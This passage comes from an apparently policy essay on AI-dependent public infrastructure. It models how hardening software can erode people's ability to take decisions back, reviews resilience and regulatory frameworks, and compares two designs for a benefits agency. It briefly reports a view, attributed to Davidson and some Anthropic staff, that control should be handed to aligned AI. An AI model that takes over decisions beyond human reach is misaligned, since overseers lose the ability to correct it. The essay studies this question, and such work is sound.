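A small model makes the conditions clearer. All its numbers are invented. Let *d* be the share of a function that people can no longer take back, such as the share of housing claims that no officer could decide without the software. Then

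*d' = g(1 − d) − mrd*

where *d'* is the yearly change in *d*. Each year people lose their grip on a fraction *g* of what they could still take back. Failures or drills happen *r* times a year, and each restores a fraction *m* of what people have lost. The share settles where the two terms cancel, at *d = g/(g + mr)*.

| With *g* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2 | *r* | Lasting share people cannot take back |
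|---|---|---|
| Before hardening, one failure a year | 1 | 0.33 |
| After hardening, one failure in ten years | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| After hardening, with planned drills | 1 | 0.33 |

The share rises slowly, from 0.33 to about 0.56 five years after hardening and about 0.68 after ten. The council would see excellent reliability figures the whole time. Planned drills, in which staff decide real claims without the software for a few days, bring the share back to 0.33 without leaving anyone unpaid.

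That result assumes that a drill teaches people as much as a real failure does, which is doubtful if staff treat drills as a formality. It also assumes that *m* is positive, and much of the disagreement about the argument is over this assumption. If an outage usually ends with the council buying more automation, *m* is negative, and hardening slows the loss of influence by preventing outages.

The model also contains no trap. Unlike the equation for the tax office, it has only one lasting state for each value of *r*, so restarting the drills always works, however late. A real trap requires recovery to get harder as people lose more. Suppose each failure or drill restores a fraction 0.6(1 − *d*)² of what people have lost, because retraining takes both experienced teachers and working offices to learn in, and both become scarce as *d* rises. With one drill a year, *d* settles at 0.21 if it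 starts below 0.79, but rises slowly towards 1 if it starts above 0.79. With one failure in ten years, *d* heads towards 1 from any starting point. A council that hardened its system when *d* was 0.21 would therefore have about fifteen years to restart yearly drills. After that, yearly drills would no longer bring *d* back down.

### Anthropocene traps

Resilience scholars have discussed AI mainly as one of several global traps. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) borrow from biology the idea of an evolutionary trap, in which a behaviour that once helped an animal survive now harms it. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because they cannot tell it from food. An "Anthropocene trap" is a similar process on a global scale. It starts with a practice that helps people, has or may later have harmful effects, and contains a mechanism that makes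 it hard to escape.

The researchers identified 14 such traps in workshops and seminars from 2020 to 2022, mostly with colleagues at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. They placed each trap in one or more of four phases: initiation, scaling, masking (when people fail to act on early signs of harm) and trapping. Two of the traps are relevant to AI-dependent infrastructure.

| Trap | Indicator | Phase | Trend | What makes it hard to leave |
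|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure lock-in | Fossil fuel infrastructure | Masking or trapping | Mixed | Constraints such as sunk costs |
| Technological autonomy | AI and robotics | Scaling or masking | Growing | Technologies rarely disappear once invented |

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues define the trap of technological autonomy as a reliance on automation that backfires if the systems become misaligned with human needs. They judged that it is at an earlier stage than most other traps and that it makes eight of them worse. Only global division, short-termism and overconsumption worsen as many. Across all pairs of traps, they rated about 45 per cent of the effects as reinforcing and 3 per cent as dampening.

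These ratings are expert opinion, and three of the researchers made most of them. The team calls the assessment a first step rather than conclusive. The indicator for technological autonomy mainly tracks the spread of AI and robots, but a technology can spread without people losing control of it. The rating for infrastructure lock-in concerns fossil fuels, so it isn't evidence about data centres.

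The masking phase most resembles the argument about hardening, because in both cases people continue a practice whose harms they do not see. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues attribute masking mainly to distance, as when shoppers never see the forest a product came from, but hardening would hide the problem from people who use the service every day.

They also distinguish Anthropocene traps from rigidity traps. A rigidity trap is a fixed state, whereas many Anthropocene traps are paths of continuing change that are hard to leave, such as the race between new antibiotics and resistant bacteria. AI probably fits the second description better. The invented council might replace its models every year, so an observer looking for suppressed novelty would find constant innovation, even though officers still decided none of the claims.

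*Position* uses this framework to predict that AI systems optimised for speed or narrow tasks will reinforce such traps, hiding risks as they build up and narrowing future options. It also predicts that systems designed on its own principles will have measurably different effects, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

Nobody appears to have measured whether hardening AI-dependent infrastructure reduces people's influence over it. The evidence on lost skills is about the effects of using AI, whether or not it has been hardened, and the work on lock-in is mostly theory and expert judgement. There also seems to be no systematic evidence on how often an outage of an AI system leads an organisation to rely on it less.

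A study could fill part of this gap without waiting for a disaster. Researchers could follow 50 public offices that use similar AI systems. Once a year, staff in each office would decide a sample of old cases without AI, and the researchers would record how many they got right and how long it took. They would also record outages, drills, backup measures and how long each office took to carry out a change in the rules. If the argument is right, offices that add only machine backups should lose more of their ability to decide cases without AI than offices that also hold drills. Offices that depend heavily on AI have more reason to harden it, so the researchers would need to account for how dependent each office was at the start.

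### Is it bad to cede decisions to AI?

Some people who work on AI disagree with the argument's premise that losing human influence is a harm. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. According to The Straits Times, rival executives Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI objected, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

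Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei distinguished AI that governs people, which he opposes, from AI that carries out a task such as driving a car.

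Infrastructure blurs that distinction. Processing a housing claim is a task and deciding who gets help first is part of governing, but the council's software does both at once. An engineer who adds a backup for the task also adds one for the political decision, probably without anyone having voted on whether that decision should have a backup.

Davidson makes the case for handing decisions to AI. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI truly aligned with human interests might do better in all three respects, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. On this view, hardening a good arrangement is no more objectionable than protecting a democracy from a coup.

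Someone who accepts all this might still want people to be able to take the decisions back, in case the AI is less well aligned than it seemed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the software's decisions are worth 10 units more than the officers' and a 10 per cent chance that they are worth 50 less. Handing the decisions over permanently is then worth 4 units on average. If the council can spend 1 unit on keeping officers in practice, and that limits the loss in the bad case to 5, the average rises to 7.5. This assumes that people would take the decisions back only when the AI was doing worse than the officers. They might also do so when it was doing better, or an autocrat might do so in their name, and anyone who trusts AI more than they trust voters will count that against keeping the option.

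## What "resilience for whom" asks of AI policy

British internet searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The term can cover both a bank's backup servers and a tenant's right to challenge a decision made by software. We can tell such uses apart by asking which function a rule protects, against what, for whose benefit and over what period. It also helps to ask who can stop using the software, because a firm may be free to change its supplier even if its customers cannot avoid the software.

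### Rules for banks and their suppliers

Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had to comply with the *DORA regulation* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act. It covers digital services that firms buy from outside, which can include an AI model that a bank rents to assess loans. For critical or important functions, a firm needs an exit strategy that lets it leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients a worse service. The firm must test this strategy and review it periodically.

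The European Union also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps the service running. European supervisors designate some suppliers as critical, partly because they would be hard to replace, and then check whether clients can move their data and applications elsewhere. They have designated 19 so far, according to the law firm Katten's briefing *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. A bank that only bought extra backup from its existing supplier would become more dependent on that supplier. DORA's exit rules discourage this dependence, so the law does more than harden services.

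The British regime for "critical third parties" focuses on suppliers. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could hit many financial firms at once, and three regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), jointly oversee them. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight of them began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). One of those three, the payments company Form3, runs its services across several cloud providers, which is a clear example of hardening.

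Oversight covers only the resilience of the systemic services that these nine companies provide to finance. Millions of people benefit if their wages arrive and their cards work. But the regime does nothing for a customer who is wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software, because the software was running normally.

### Another supplier, or people?

DORA is fairly clear that an exit plan must let a firm take "the contracted ICT services and the relevant data" away from one supplier and either transfer them to another or bring them in-house. Since the digital service itself moves, "in-house" most naturally means that the bank runs the software.

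The article allows a bank to plan to return the work to people. However, if the AI approves loans in minutes and loan officers would need two weeks, the bank would struggle to show that the switch would not harm the quality of its service. DORA's exit test therefore favours replacing the AI with another automated system.

This is sensible for much of finance, since nobody could clear a country's card payments by hand. It is less sensible for decisions such as who gets a mortgage, which people made until recently and might one day want to make again.

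Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) come closer to the problem in *Load-Bearing*, which makes proposals for American infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course, and they want safeguards in place before reversal becomes too expensive. They also point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator whose only fallback is a second AI supplier may lose both suppliers in a large blackout.

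### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors, faults and attacks, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

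These duties exist to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Act is a better answer to "for whom?" than the financial rules are. But it does not require a benefits agency to keep enough staff to decide claims after somebody stops the software. An overseer who knows that stopping it would mean thousands of people go unpaid has a strong reason to keep it running.

The duties on robustness and oversight do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for benefits systems on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The duties were postponed partly because the European standards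 bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026, those bodies had published only one of the standards that organisations need.

Enforcing the rules without standards would have left agencies guessing how to comply. But the delay also gives agencies time to automate and lose their staff before the rules apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

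| | DORA | UK regime | AI Act, high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Financial firms' digital operations | Suppliers' systemic services to finance | Safe and lawful use of an AI system |
| Against what | IT failures, attacks, failing suppliers | Disruption spreading from a shared supplier | Errors, faults, attacks and misuse |
| For whom | Firms, their clients, financial stability | Financial stability, firms, their customers | People the system could harm |
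| Over what period | The contract and the move to the next one | As long as the supplier stays designated | As long as the system is in use |
| Who can leave | The firm | The firm, under separate rules | The organisation using the system |

None of these rules gives a borrower or claimant the right to have a person decide instead, although EU data protection law does in some cases. The AI Act does give a right to an explanation of AI's role in certain decisions.

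### Whose resilience the reformers mean

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses "resilience" to mean the resilience of society as a whole. It argues that this is the most neglected defence against AI risk and must become central. The researchers expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a company that makes its own model safe cannot protect anyone from a person who uses a different model, and governments cannot count on keeping capable models away from people who would misuse them. Securing hospital computers, however, helps against an attack whichever model the attacker uses.

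This is a good argument for spending more on resilience, which can help a hospital restore its records after an attack. It is a weaker argument for relying on resilience where harm is irreversible, such as deaths from an engineered disease. Kapoor and colleagues do want a broad portfolio of defences, including work on making AI pursue its intended goals, but they leave open who should pay. If taxpayers fund the defences while AI companies keep the profits, the old complaint that resilience shifts burdens onto the public applies here too.

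Kapoor and colleagues also recognize that resilience can protect the wrong things. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms, and they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI, where institutions keep out a useful technology. The same objection ought to apply to the opposite problem, in which an agency can no longer function without its software.

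Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as spreading at breakneck pace and think the time for action is short. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, think slow human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if they are right, slow adoption doesn't make it safe to wait, because reversing it also requires organisational change. An agency that took five years to automate might need another five to rebuild its staff.

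Two essays in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), a collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, start with the people subject to decisions made by AI. Both are arguments rather than studies. Rotenberg (2026), who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, sees resilience as a property of institutions, because individuals cannot realistically find the errors in a complex system by themselves. Rotenberg wants bans on some uses of AI, regulators with real powers, and a right to contest decisions. In this view, an explanation is not enough unless the person can also reach a human decision-maker and get the outcome changed.

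Australia's Robodebt scheme, though much simpler than modern AI, supports the point about institutions. It used averaged income figures to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against individual debts, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method. Nobody published the rulings, so contesting a debt helped the people who did it and almost nobody else. The government gave up the method only in late 2019, during a federal court case, and later repaid more than 700 million Australian dollars.

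Barrio (2026) is concerned with people who live under systems that others designed, especially in the Global South. For Barrio, resilience requires the ability to step outside a system, question its premises and refuse unjust outcomes. Without that ability, adapting to AI is closer to dependency. But Barrio also expects many places to adopt AI because nothing else can reach enough people. A right to refuse may do little in those places, since a patient with no doctor within a day's travel can refuse an AI clinic only by going without care. The right has to come with funding, and Barrio also calls for social protection and stronger public institutions.

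### One agency, two designs

A hypothetical benefits agency shows how these answers conflict. It receives 2,000 claims a week, or 104,000 a year. Each AI supplier charges £1 million a year, and its system is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. An officer can decide 20 claims a week by hand, at £100 a claim.

Design A has two suppliers, either of which can handle every claim. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the year. That gives 99.99 per cent availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

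Design B has one supplier and ten officers, who decide a random tenth of the claims by hand. Once a quarter, the agency switches the software off for a day, and the officers handle the most urgent claims.

Design A is far better at avoiding ordinary outages, but the 53-minute figure holds only if the two suppliers fail independently. If just 5 per cent of each supplier's downtime comes from faults at a cloud company they share, the joint downtime rises to about five hours. Either way, someone who expects a decision this week will hardly notice an outage that lasts an afternoon.

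Long failures matter more. If one supplier goes bankrupt, Design A carries on with the other. But suppose a cyberattack disables all the AI systems for three weeks, during which 6,000 claims arrive. Under Design A nobody could decide any of them, while under Design B the ten officers, working at twice their usual pace, could decide the 1,200 most urgent and so keep the worst-off from eviction. The other 4,800 people would still have to wait.

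Officers also act as a check on the software, provided they decide each claim before they see its answer. Suppose one claim in a hundred comes from a seasonal worker, and the software wrongly refuses all of these. The officers would see about 26 such claims in three months and would probably notice that their decisions conflicted with the software's. Under Design A, a disagreement between the two suppliers' systems could reveal the same fault, unless the agency had given both suppliers the same mistaken rule.

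If ministers decided to return every claim to human officers, the agency would need 100 of them. Suppose each experienced officer can train two recruits in six months, and the recruits can then train others. Design B's ten officers would become 30 after six months and 90 after a year. Design A would have no experienced officers to train the first recruits.

Neither design gives claimants any power by itself. An agency could employ ten officers and never let a claimant speak to one. If the law gave claimants a right to a hearing under Design A but not under Design B, they might well be better off with A. Design B does add people who know how to decide a claim, which makes a right to a hearing more useful.

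| | Design A | Design B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned downtime a year | 53 minutes | 88 hours | 53 minutes |
| Planned switch-offs a year | None | 4 days | 4 days |
| Claims decided in a three-week failure of all AI | 0 of 6,000 | 1,200 of 6,000 | 1,200 of 6,000 |
| Officers in practice | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly cost | £2.0 million | £2.2 million | £3.2 million |

The costs for Design B and the combination include £160,000 for the drills. Design B would be the cheaper of the two designs if officers cost less than about £81 a claim. Even the combination costs less than a third of the £10.4 million the agency would pay to decide every claim by hand.

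Combining the designs would help claimants little, because the second supplier mostly saves hours that few of them would miss. For roughly the same extra £1 million, the agency could hire ten more officers and keep a tested plan for switching suppliers, much as DORA requires of banks. It could then decide 2,400 claims during the three-week failure. An ambulance dispatch service should choose differently, because a delay of minutes can kill a patient.

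### Turning the comparison into law

Lawmakers could require agencies to show each year that their staff can do a stated share of the work without AI. One objection is the cost, but a more troubling one is that people may do the job worse than the software. If the software gets 4 per cent of claims wrong and officers get 8 per cent wrong, giving a tenth of claims to officers produces 416 extra mistakes a year. The agency could avoid many of these by using the software to check their decisions afterwards and sending disagreements to a second officer, at further cost.

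The case for a human fallback is strongest where software makes judgements about people and an urgent case can still wait a few hours. Some people would call such a fallback outdated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity, and few offices keep oil lamps in case of a power cut. But hospitals do keep generators, and electricity doesn't decide who qualifies for a pension. Where only a machine is fast enough, as in screening card payments for fraud, the fallback has to be a simpler machine or a reduced service.

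A right to have an officer reconsider a refusal would slow the service. If 5 per cent of claimants used it, their cases would take up half of the ten officers' time. If 20 per cent did, the officers would need two years to get through one year's cases. The agency could hire more officers or give priority to people who risk losing their homes, but it should not make complaining difficult to keep the numbers down. Robodebt also suggests that a regulator should be able to contest a rule on behalf of everyone it affects, including people who never complain.

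Exit can mean that the agency leaves its supplier or that a claimant avoids the software. To help the agency leave, the law could require the supplier to hand over data, decision rules and past decisions in a form that others can use. Every extra copy could be stolen, though, and detailed rules would help fraudsters. Restricting the copies to the agency and an independent auditor would reduce these risks but not remove them. To help claimants avoid the software, the law could allow anyone to ask for an officer from the start. That would help people who distrust the software, but if they turned out to be mostly well-informed and confident, they would take up officers' time that others needed more.

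With an expiry date, the agency's permission to use AI for a task would lapse after, say, five years unless elected representatives renewed it. But they might lose a good system through neglect. In July 2023, the US Congress let the legal authority expire for a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists, and inspections stopped. An expiry date also depends on the human fallback, because if people couldn't take over the task, the vote to renew would be a formality.

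A panel of claimants chosen by lot could also review the agency. It might see the results of drills and the error rates for different groups, and have the power to force a public vote on a rule. Without that power, officials could ignore the panel. Reviews take time, and members would need help to understand the technical evidence. The panel might also choose badly, because most claimants gain from quick decisions and could outvote the few whom the software treats badly. The error rates for each group would at least show who was harmed by that choice.

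### When the wrong people want to reverse course

A government hostile to welfare could misuse these measures by letting the permission to use AI expire without hiring any officers, or by calling repeated drills until claimants gave up. The tax office model has the same weakness, because an office that is easy to reform is also easy to corrupt.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by protecting the payment more firmly than the method of deciding claims. Parliament might require only an ordinary vote to replace the software, but make the agency pay claimants provisionally if decisions take more than a month. A government that dropped the software out of spite would still have to pay claimants.

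Another safeguard is to make a system easy to suspend but slow to abolish. Suppose abolition requires votes in two successive years, and that 80 per cent of majorities for sound changes last that long but only 20 per cent of majorities for abusive ones do. The rule would then block four in five abusive changes, but it would also block one in five sound changes and delay the rest by a year. The real percentages are unknown, and some abusive majorities last for decades.

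Hardened systems can also serve bad actors. Under Design A, a minister who wanted to cut off an unpopular minority would only need to change the software's instructions, and the second supplier would help keep the new policy running. Under Design B, officers would see some of the refusals and might object, resign or talk to a journalist. This protection is modest, since officials have often gone along with worse, but Design A lacks it because the software follows its instructions.

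No voting rule can stop someone who controls every body that votes. Where no one has that control, how hard it should be to reverse a decision depends on how hard the resulting loss would be to repair. If the agency dropped its software by mistake, it could buy it again within months, but it might need years to replace its last experienced officers. This is a reason to make it easier to switch off the software than to dismiss the people who can work without it.
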